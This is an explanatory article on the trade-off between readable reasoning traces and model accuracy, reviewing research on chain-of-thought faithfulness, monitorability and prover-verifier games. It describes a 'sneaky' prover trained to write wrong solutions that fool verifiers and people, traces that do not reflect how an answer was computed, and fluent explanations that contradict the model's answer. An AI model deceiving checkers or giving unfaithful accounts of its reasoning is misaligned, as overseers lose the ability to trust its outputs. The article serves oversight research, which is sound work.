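# Readable Reasoning Traces and Model Accuracy: Evidence for a Trade-off

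## What is a reasoning trace, and what would it mean to make one readable?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. For a school arithmetic problem, the trace may be two lines of working. A reasoning model, which developers have trained to write at length before it answers, may write many pages for a hard mathematics problem. Models usually answer hard questions better with a trace than without one. People also want to read the trace to check the answer or catch the model misbehaving. These two uses may conflict. Several studies have found that models trained to write traces people can follow give fewer right answers, while others have found no loss.

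### Why writing helps the answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the sequence so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers that a forward pass goes through once. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is.

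Inside the stack of layers, information moves up, or sideways to later tokens, but never down. The lower layers therefore can't use a result that emerges near the top unless the model writes it out as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which acts as the model's working memory.

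*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this argument mathematically by comparing Transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Without a trace, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, a class that circuits of constant depth can handle. This small class excludes deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, such a Transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. In the paper's experiments, a trace helped greatly on tasks like repeated squaring, where no step can begin before the previous one ends, and it helped models with few layers most.

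The content of the tokens matters, not just their number. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that replacing the trace with filler or a restatement of the question lowers accuracy to the limit of what the model can do without a trace.

A reasoning trace doesn't have to be readable to people. The model could write its intermediate results in a private code, as long as it can use them in the next forward pass. Korbak and colleagues accept this possibility but expect traces to be mostly in ordinary language, because models first learn from human text and tend to keep using words as people do.

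### How training shapes the trace

A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples until it gives high probability to text like them. Here, each example consists of a question, a trace and an answer. The model learns the style of the example traces along with whatever in them helps it answer correctly. In distillation, a larger model generates the examples used to train a smaller one.

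In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a question, a program compares each final answer with the known right one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trace itself is not graded. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common recipe in which a model is fine-tuned on long traces first and then trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a typical model produced this way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning stage as a search for the traces most useful for reaching a rewarded answer. If jumbled notes lead to the right answer as often as clear prose does, this reward does not distinguish between them.

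### One sum, four traces

Suppose a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 45 pencils. How many are left? All four models below give the correct answer, 39.

| | Trace | How the model reached 39 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 boxes of 12 make 84 pencils. 84 − 45 = 39. | It wrote 84 and then used it. |
| B | 7 boxes of 12 make 84 pencils. 84 − 45 = 39. | It had computed 39 before writing a word, and the trace played no part. |
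| C | 7 12s 70 14 八十四 off 40 44 off 5 ok ok 39 | It used the numbers it wrote. |
| D | 7 boxes of 12 make 74 pencils. 74 − 45 = 39. | Not by the steps as written, which would give 29. |

Readability is how easily a person can follow a trace. A, B and D are equally readable, and C is less so. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call this "legibility" in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* and score it from 0 to 4. A trace based on a wrong idea can still get full marks if a person can follow it and it stays in the language of the question. They separately score "coverage", which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. C would do well on coverage because it includes all the intermediate numbers, although the reader has to decode them (八十四 is Chinese for 84).

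Readability scores depend a good deal on the reader. In tests by Emmons and colleagues, which used correct answers to very hard questions, a language model rated DeepSeek-R1's traces at 99.2% of the maximum for legibility. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, showed traces from the same model on questions about overlapping dates to 25 people, who rated their understanding of the reasoning at about 3.5 out of 5. The questions differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the people found the traces harder to follow than the language model's rating would imply.

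Step correctness means that the statements in a trace are true and follow from one another. Trace D lacks it because it contains two errors, which cancel out to give the right answer. Real models often reach right answers through incorrect traces too. In small models fine-tuned by Bhambri and colleagues, right answers followed incorrect traces in 25.7% of cases on the questions about dates and in 71.54% on a set of simple reading-comprehension puzzles.

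Checkability is how reliably a weaker reader, human or model, can tell from a solution whether its answer is right. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-part definition for a prover model that writes solutions and a verifier model that judges them.

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
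- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including a prover trained to fool it.

No single trace can establish this. A verifier that accepts A must also reject an equally fluent solution ending in 49. D poses a different problem, because a careful reader who notices the false product may reject a correct answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, drop the requirement that the prover always be right from completeness, arguing that a model can fail some problems and still write checkable solutions to others.

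Faithfulness is whether a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Models A and B differ in faithfulness even though their traces are identical. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful only if the model's internal activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. A cruder test is to edit the trace. If we change 84 to 94 and let the model continue, model A should answer 49, while model B should still answer 39. This test can mislead because a model that does use its trace may also correct the wrong product.

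Cases like B are most likely on easy questions. Emmons and colleagues measure only hard tasks because, on a simple one, the model may write the trace after the fact to justify its answer. More tasks are also becoming simple for models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without a trace.

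Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a property of a model's behaviour from its trace. It depends on the model, the observer and the property. For example, an observer can predict the answer perfectly from trace B but will be wrong about whether the model used the product it wrote down.

Li and colleagues describe a case where these properties did not occur together. They had a model look for security flaws in code and suppressed the internal signal associated with one of its stated reasoning steps. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated step mattered to the answer. But when a jury of three language models graded the analyses, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, its accuracy was 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have scored by always choosing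 the most common grade.

This literature has no settled vocabulary. Emmons and colleagues use "legibility" to mean how easy reasoning is to follow, while Kirchner and colleagues measure it by whether readers judge solutions correctly. Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution "faithful" if it keeps the original's final answer, a definition that doesn't cover the computation behind that answer.

### Where readability can enter

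Developers can make traces readable at four points, the earliest of which is the choice of training examples. Bhambri and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned models on DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, on summaries of them, on explanations of them, and on short traces they built using rules.

Reinforcement learning offers another way to shape the trace, because the reward can cover more than the final answer. Kirchner and colleagues add a small verifier's score to the reward. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for being informative about the model's own output, without a verifier or human labels. Such rewards act directly on the trace, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this pressure could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

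A developer can also constrain the model while it writes, without changing its training. The constraint may be an instruction to use one language, or a fixed format such as a list of sub-questions or a symbolic notation.

The remaining option is to leave the model's trace unconstrained and rewrite it afterwards. Kim and Lee train a "translator" model to do this. Applied to C, it might produce something like A. The answer need not change, but the person reads a different text from the one the model used. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the hesitations and corrections in the original and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

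### The legibility tax and the choice of baseline

The legibility tax is the accuracy lost by training for readable or checkable output, a phrase that Kirchner and colleagues brought into the study of language models' solutions. As a formula:

legibility tax = accuracy of the model trained for accuracy alone − accuracy of the readable model

Both models should start from the same base model and use the same data and compute. Published experiments seldom meet all these conditions, and many report several baselines, which can give quite different results. The table gives two examples, in percentage points, where a positive result is a loss of accuracy and a negative result is a gain. One is Kim and Lee's prover, trained on school mathematics with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues'. The other is Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned on correct, rule-generated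 traces for the questions about dates.

| Readable model | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Baseline minus readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable prover, 22.3 | Trained only for right answers | 57.0 | 34.7 |
| Checkable prover, 22.3 | Untrained | 9.6 | −12.7 |
| Correct traces, 52.88 | Fine-tuned on incorrect traces | 63.88 | 11.0 |
| Correct traces, 52.88 | Fine-tuned on answers, no trace | 60.33 | 7.45 |
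| Correct traces, 52.88 | Untrained | 6.35 | −46.53 |

Almost any training looks like a gain when compared with an untrained model, because the comparison attributes to readability everything else the model learned. Comparing with a model trained without traces tests whether this kind of trace is useful at all, and the result varies with the task. On a set of real search-engine questions, the effect reversed, and the same Qwen model scored 26.3% after training on correct traces but only 3.4% after training on answers alone. When the readable traces are edited versions of other traces, such as summaries of DeepSeek-R1's output, the right baseline is a model trained on the originals, because training on summaries can beat training without traces and still give lower accuracy than training on the full text.

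Even with the right baseline, the cause of an accuracy gap can be uncertain. Kim and Lee suggest that part of their 34.7-point gap may be due to the prover writing its checkable solution without reasoning first. Their translator system scored 56.9%, only about 0.1 percentage points below the model trained only for right answers, but it runs two models on every question, so the comparison no longer holds compute equal. OpenAI describes a similar trade-off, which it calls a "monitorability tax". A smaller model that writes a longer trace can come close to a larger one in capability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation per answer.

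## Do the traces that people find clearest make the best training material?

One direct way to look for a legibility tax is to fine-tune copies of the same model on several kinds of trace, ask people how clear each kind is, and compare the clarity ranking with the ranking by model accuracy. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati did this in a short workshop paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). They also included the experiment in the longer *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, which appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

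The ranking of traces by reader ratings was nearly the reverse of their ranking by model accuracy. Readers gave DeepSeek-R1's long raw traces the lowest ratings, but models trained on them were usually the most accurate. Very short traces written by a program got the highest ratings, and models trained on them were among the least accurate. The kinds of trace differed in much more than clarity, so this result is weaker evidence for a legibility tax than it looks.

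### Four ways to explain one answer

The questions are about overlapping dates and come from a dataset called CoTemp QA. Each comes with a list of dated facts about someone's jobs or positions, and the model has to find the facts whose dates overlap with the one in the question. Bhambri and colleagues used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing. They fine-tuned four student models: Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, so all four are small by current standards.

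The researchers used four kinds of training traces. For the first, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer the training questions and kept the traces that ended in a right answer. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write two further versions of each trace, a summary of under 100 words and an after-the-fact explanation. For the explanation, they gave it the question, the trace, the answer and a message that the answer was correct. A program produced the fourth kind without using R1, by filling in a template that names the type of overlap between the dates and copies out the relevant facts.

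One question in the human study asks which position Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, a nineteenth-century Canadian politician, held while a member of the House of Commons of Canada. The list of facts includes some that are plainly false, such as that he was President of Singapore. The correct answer is both Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate.

| Kind of trace | Abridged content | Rough length |
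|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Alright, let's tackle this problem step by step." It finds the dates of his House of Commons term and checks nine other positions against them, for example "President of Singapore: May 9, 1874 — after his term, no overlap." It ends with both right positions. | 240 words |
| Summary | It gives the dates of the House of Commons term and of the two overlapping positions, and ends with both. | 70 words |
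| Explanation | "Alright, the user wants a detailed explanation". It finds both overlaps, then argues that nobody can sit in the Commons and the Senate at once, and ends with Premier of Quebec alone. | 145 words |
| Rule-built | It gives the type of overlap as "mix", then: "I need to use the following facts to answer the question", followed by the two facts. | 60 words |

The explanation contradicts the answer. It also reads like another reasoning trace and even includes a remark about what the user wants. The rule-built trace is correct, but it contains no reasoning about dates. It lists the relevant facts without showing how to select them.

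### What readers thought of them

The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each person only one kind of trace, with 25 people per kind. (The workshop paper gives the total as 125 in one place.) Everyone read the same five questions, each with the facts, the model's answer and a trace, and after each question rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 5. At the end they rated how demanding and frustrating the task had been, using items from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

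| Item | R1 | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me see why the model answered as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
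| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but they are probably averages, because the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number.

R1's traces, which the researchers called "least interpretable", were rated worst on every item. Their clarity ratings were still above the midpoint of the scale. People could more or less follow these traces but found it tiring. The differences in clarity between R1's traces and each of the other kinds were statistically significant. In mental demand, R1's traces differed significantly from the rule-built ones, but not from the summaries (p = 0.055) or the explanations (p = 0.21).

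Readers said they understood the summaries as well as the rule-built traces. They also reported more effort with the rule-built traces (2.86) than with the summaries (2.39) or the explanations (2.17).

The participants rated how clear a trace felt, which may differ from how much they understood. They never had to find an error or decide whether an answer was right. By contrast, *Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, measured how well 559 people solved reasoning problems with or without traces.

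The questionnaire also uses "faithfulness" for the two items about gaps and consistency with the facts, but neither tests whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. They may not test completeness well either. Readers gave the rule-built traces 4.72 for having no major gaps, although those traces leave out the whole comparison of dates. On questions this simple, readers can probably make the comparison themselves without noticing that it is missing.

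### What the models learned from them

Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in all four students except Qwen3-8B, with the largest advantage in Llama-3.2-1B. In all four, the rule-built traces gave lower accuracy than the summaries or the explanations. The workshop paper presents these results in a bar chart rather than a table, so the order of the trace types is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

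The comparison between R1's traces and the rule-built ones can't show whether readability explains this order, because the two have so little in common. A student trained on R1's traces learns to go through the facts one at a time, compare the dates and write down the result, while one trained on the rule-built traces has to pick the right facts in one go. R1's longer traces give the model more written steps in which to work out the answer.

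The order of the template may also hurt. It starts with the type of overlap, which depends on comparing the dates, so the student has to predict the type before writing down any of the relevant facts. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on these traces, named the right type in 47.06% of cases and the right facts in 78.99%. A program could easily produce equally clear traces that list the dates first, compare them, and only then name the type. If students trained on those traces did better, the problem would be this template rather than clear traces in general.

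Comparing R1's traces with their summaries is fairer, because the summaries come from the same reasoning and readers found them much clearer. Training on the traces still gave better results for three of the four students. But the summaries are shorter and leave out most of the positions that R1 considered and rejected, which the students may have needed.

Shortening a trace can also help. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues deleted the text that came after the answer had enough support, and models fine-tuned on the shortened traces did better. Which text is removed probably matters more than how much is removed.

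A cleaner experiment would change one property of the traces and hold the rest fixed. *Style over Substance* (2025) comes closer. It compares training on a reasoning model's own traces with training on an ordinary model's traces, to which the researchers added only the structure and wording typical of reasoning models. To test readability in the same way, researchers could rewrite R1's traces in clear sentences while keeping every check and intermediate result. Bhambri and colleagues did not include such a condition.

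Two details of the training could also have affected the results. The R1 traces, summaries and explanations cover only questions that R1 got right, while the rule-built traces came from a separate dataset without that filter. The students may therefore have trained on different numbers of questions, though any difference should have favoured the rule-built traces. The researchers also capped each training example at 1,024 tokens, so the student would have lost the end of any R1 trace that ran past the cap, including the answer. If that happened, the true advantage of R1 traces could be larger than measured, but the researchers don't report how many examples reached the cap.

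### Correct traces against deliberately wrong ones

The ACL paper also reports an experiment on step correctness, in which the researchers filled in the rule-built template with the wrong type of overlap and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct final answer. For Chauveau, the wrong trace gives the type as "during" and selects the false claim that he was Prime Minister of Albania in August 1874. A third group of students trained on questions and answers without traces.

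They also ran this experiment on two other datasets. MARCO QA pairs real Bing queries with long passages of web text. Facebook's bAbI consists of short made-up stories that test simple kinds of deduction. The table gives task accuracy in percent, with the best result in each row in italics.

| Dataset | Student | Correct traces | Wrong traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 39.55 | *45.58* | 44.65 |
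| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.88 | *63.88* | 60.33 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.02 | 79.30 | *82.88* |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | *33.7* | 28.9 | 33.4 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | *26.3* | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.41 | 86.17 | *96.5* |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 94.41 | 95.21 | *97.9* |

These results don't support a general rule that either correct or wrong traces make better training material. Correct traces won by 5 to 8 points in three of these seven rows, and wrong traces won in three others. The 11-point win for wrong traces with Qwen3-1.7B on CoTemp QA is surprising, but the same model's win on bAbI was by only about three questions out of 376. Bhambri and colleagues put the most weight on the rows where wrong traces won, and concluded in an early version of their paper that the correctness of training traces doesn't matter. Related experiments by the same group, on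 models trained to solve mazes, point in the same direction.

The wrong traces may also have been more informative than they look. On CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B named the right facts in 73.62% of its traces after training on wrong ones, compared with 79.4% after training on correct ones. I would expect a model that had learned to pick irrelevant facts to do far worse.

In five of the seven rows, students trained without traces did better than students trained on correct rule-built traces. The template therefore mostly lowered accuracy on these questions, and its low scores shouldn't be attributed to its clarity. The two exceptions are both on MARCO QA, and one is a gain of only 0.3 points. The other, Qwen3-1.7B's large gain, is hard to interpret because its score without traces is so low. Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, scored 33.4% when it was also trained without traces. Something other than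 the lack of a trace, such as the format of Qwen's answers, may have lowered Qwen's score.

Together, this table and the workshop paper show that a clear trace can be useful training material, even if a longer and messier one is better. In the workshop paper, summaries of R1's traces trained better students than either the correct or the wrong rule-built traces did. For Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, even the wrong traces had beaten training with no traces, so the summaries must have too. Readers had rated those summaries above 4 out of 5 on every clarity item.

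### What the 28% means

The best-known number from this work is 28%, but the project page and the ACL abstract use similar wording to describe different quantities. The project page gives it as a share of the correct traces, which led to correct answers only 28% of the time. In the abstract, it is a share of all the test problems, with correct traces leading to correct solutions for only 28% of them.

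The detailed results fit the second reading. After training on correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B gave a wrong answer after 42.76% of its correct traces on CoTemp QA, and so a right answer after about 57%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the share of correct traces followed by a right answer was 48%. That share was about 95% for both models on bAbI and only 5% to 7% on MARCO QA, so none of these results is close to 28%.

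We can work out where the 28% probably comes from. Qwen3-1.7B got 47% of the CoTemp QA answers wrong, and correct traces came before 44.32% of those wrong answers, or 21% of all the questions. Since these made up 42.76% of its correct traces, about 49% of all its traces must have been correct. Subtracting 21 from 49 leaves 28% of questions with both a correct trace and a right answer. The full breakdown, as a percentage of all test questions, is:

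| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 28 | 21 | 49 |
| Incorrect trace | 25 | 26 | 51 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly 57% of the time after a correct trace and 49% of the time after an incorrect one. There is a connection, but it is weak, and a reader who trusted an answer because its trace was correct would be wrong 43% of the time.

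The project page makes the stronger claim that trace correctness and answer correctness are statistically independent. It bases this on a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the two were unrelated. The authors report values of 0.34 and 2.93, both below the 3.841 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The test therefore did not detect a connection, but this does not prove independence, and 2.93 is not far below the threshold.

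The test also covered only students trained on wrong traces. These students rarely wrote a fully correct trace, which leaves little data for detecting a connection. On CoTemp QA, for example, the two smallest named the right type of overlap about 20% of the time. For a student trained on correct traces, the same test on the breakdown above gives a value of about 7, which is significant.

### Should training traces and explanations be separate?

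Bhambri and colleagues recommend using reasoning traces only to improve the model's performance and producing explanations for users separately. They point to OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which write a trace, a summary for the user, and an answer. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on questions simple enough for anyone to follow, and they suggest repeating the work with larger models, and with expert readers for mathematics and code. In the companion experiment, they compared only all-correct with all-wrong training sets and tried only one way of breaking the questions into steps.

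I think their advice is reasonable for someone who wants the most accurate small model and already has R1's traces. In most of their tests, replacing those traces with clearer ones made the student worse. But they haven't shown that clarity was the reason, and one of their own examples shows a risk in separating the traces used for training from the explanations people read. The Chauveau explanation is fluent and confident, and even cites a point about the Canadian constitution, but it defends a different answer from the one the model gave. Readers rated explanations of this kind 4.29 out of 5 for consistency with the facts.

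## How much accuracy is lost when a model is rewarded for solutions that others can check?

Bhambri and colleagues trained models to imitate traces chosen in advance. Another approach is to let a model write freely and reward it when a weaker reader can check its solution. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game. On school mathematics, their model ended up about 20 percentage points less accurate than one rewarded only for right answers. This gap is the original legibility tax. Some of it probably comes from the game's design rather than from checkability itself. Most later experiments, which required less of the model, have found smaller losses or none.

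### A round of the game

The prover is a large model from the GPT-4 family that writes solutions to word problems. The verifier is a model from the same family, trained with roughly a thousandth of the prover's compute. It scores how likely a solution to a given problem is to be right. The problems came from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math questions, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. Half went to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem.

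Each round has four steps.

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. A prompt tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", with equal probability. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
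4. They reset both models to their original weights and add the new solutions to the verifier's training pool. Nothing else carries over.

The sneaky role exists to expose the verifier's weaknesses. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover sets the problem up correctly but multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. By round 3, it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are now correct and the mistake is in the reading of the question, so a verifier that checks only the arithmetic would miss it.

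### What the game aims at

A checkable prover has to satisfy completeness (its solutions are right and the verifier accepts them) and soundness (no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted). In symbols, let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x and 0 if it does not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. For a helpful prover h:

- Completeness: for every x, correct(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1.
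- Soundness: for every x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The prover's reward, r(v, q), depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. If it does (right when helpful, wrong when sneaky), q is 1, and otherwise q is 0. Kirchner and colleagues require two things of this reward:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing each is.
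- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

They prove that, with such a reward, the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. An outcome is stable if, once the verifier has committed to a way of scoring and the prover has responded as well as it can, neither could do better by changing. If some wrong solution still got a high score, for instance, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which no real model can be, and it doesn't establish that training will reach the stable outcome.

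### The reward they used in practice

The 20-point gap came from a reward called Signed Relative Convincingness, which does not follow these rules. Kirchner and colleagues also tried one that does, Correctness-Gated Convincingness, but it gave worse results. Signed Relative Convincingness compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gets the difference between its score and the average, with a minus sign if the solution doesn't fit the role.

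Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, with invented verifier scores that average 1.0:

| Solution | Verifier score | Correctness-gated reward | Reward behind the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0.2 | −2 | −1 |

In the last column, a correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than a wrong one that convinces the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues chose this ordering because putting convincingness first helped the training converge. With the correctness-gated reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles. The verifier could then tell which prover had written a solution without finding the mistake in it, and it did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers did not show those solutions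 to people, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model would lose as much accuracy if its reward always put correctness first.

### What happened to accuracy and to human judgement

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward for right answers alone. Its accuracy rose well above that of the game's prover, but it began to solve each question in several ways, one after another. Late in training, its text was largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right.

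The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether whole solutions were valid, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, from two points in the correctness-only training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model. The researchers left out problems that a model always got right or always got wrong, about a third of the problems in each round, and dropped four people who did no better than chance, leaving 15,983 judgements.

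| Model | Task accuracy | How people did when judging its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 40% | Reliably told right from wrong |
| Trained for right answers only | about 80% | Slower, with nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover, last round | about 60% | About as well as before training |

The 60% and 80% figures come from Kim and Lee's summary of the results, which the original paper shows mainly in charts. The 40% figure is an inference from OpenAI's statement that the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training.

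The gap narrowed as the game went on. The helpful prover got more answers right, and people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. The experiment stopped after a few rounds, so it is unclear how much further the gap would have narrowed.

People got worse at judging the correctness-only solutions mainly on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful. But the 45-second time limit makes these solutions look worse than they might to a reader with more time. A solution that works through a problem three times may take longer than that to read, even if every line is clear. The time limit would not explain the unintelligible text from late in training.

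The human results are also better for the helpful prover than for soundness. In a pilot study with 10 people and a one-minute limit, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. If the result is right, the game made the model's honest solutions easier for people to judge but also trained it to write wrong solutions that were harder to catch.

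The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was ten times smaller still, with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one prover answered the question about Shawna's father with 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check solutions at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

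### How much of the gap comes from checkability?

The correctness-only model was trained only to get answers right, while the game's prover used the same weights for both roles and spent half of its attempts learning to get answers wrong. Its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest may be due to the shared weights. In the main runs, they also ended a round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, and the helpful prover may not have been at its best at that point. They trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers, but they don't report training a separate helpful prover against the same verifiers, which would have shown how much the double role reduced accuracy.

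The prover also has to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads. Kirchner and colleagues say this may make their estimate of the trade-off too pessimistic. Kim and Lee's translator largely avoided the loss of accuracy.

The comparison also depends on when the correctness-only model stops training. That model became less legible as it trained, so an earlier version would have been less accurate but easier to check. The fairest comparison would be between the game's prover and the version whose solutions people judge as accurately as the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, but they knew of no principled way to choose when.

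Closing a 20-point gap may take a little extra computation or a lot. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed measuring such a loss by the extra computation a safer model needs when answering to match the original model. If the safer model always has to write two solutions and keep the better one, this alignment tax is 100%. The game produces a verifier that could choose the better solution. However, the published tests of how well it chooses use sets of solutions deliberately made half right and half wrong, so they don't show how many attempts the 60% prover would need to reach 80%.

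The experiment is old, too. Its models were only lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text and did not write the long reasoning traces that developers now train models to write. Current models get nearly all grade-school problems right, so a 20-point loss on those problems seems unlikely. The experiment can't show whether the loss would be larger or smaller on harder problems. It could be larger because the model has more to work out, or smaller because a model that can plan at length before writing may produce a clear solution more easily.

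### Later estimates

The 34.7-point gap in Kim and Lee's small-scale version of the game is even larger than the original gap. Other researchers have used less demanding rewards and found much smaller losses in accuracy.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut off a model's trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and had three other models continue it to an answer. The first model earned a reward each time one of these "listeners" matched its answer, right or wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,250 questions and tested them on four sets of logic and reasoning problems. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets, in percent, and the legibility tax relative to training for right answers alone, in percentage points.

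| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 tax | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | | 51.5 | |
| Right answers only | 54.0 | | 54.6 | |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 5.9 | 49.3 | 5.3 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 4.2 | 50.6 | 4.0 |
| Listener agreement, then right answers separately | 53.0 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.6 |

Models trained with the last method are more accurate than the untrained models, and Sivakumaran and colleagues present this as a gain, but they are slightly less accurate than models trained for right answers. The average gives equal weight to test sets of very different sizes, one of which has only 120 questions. On the largest, with 3,259 logic puzzles, accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with training for right answers for Qwen3 and 1.7 points lower for Phi-4.

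The combined reward did badly because the part for right answers stopped improving during training. Kirchner and colleagues also combined both aims in one reward, so part of their gap could have the same cause. But the two experiments used different tasks, the listeners here were about as large as the model they were reading, and nobody trained a sneaky model to mislead them. The gain in readability was also modest. A language model rated the legibility of Qwen3's traces at 94.1 out of 100 after the two-stage training and 91.1 after training for right answers only.

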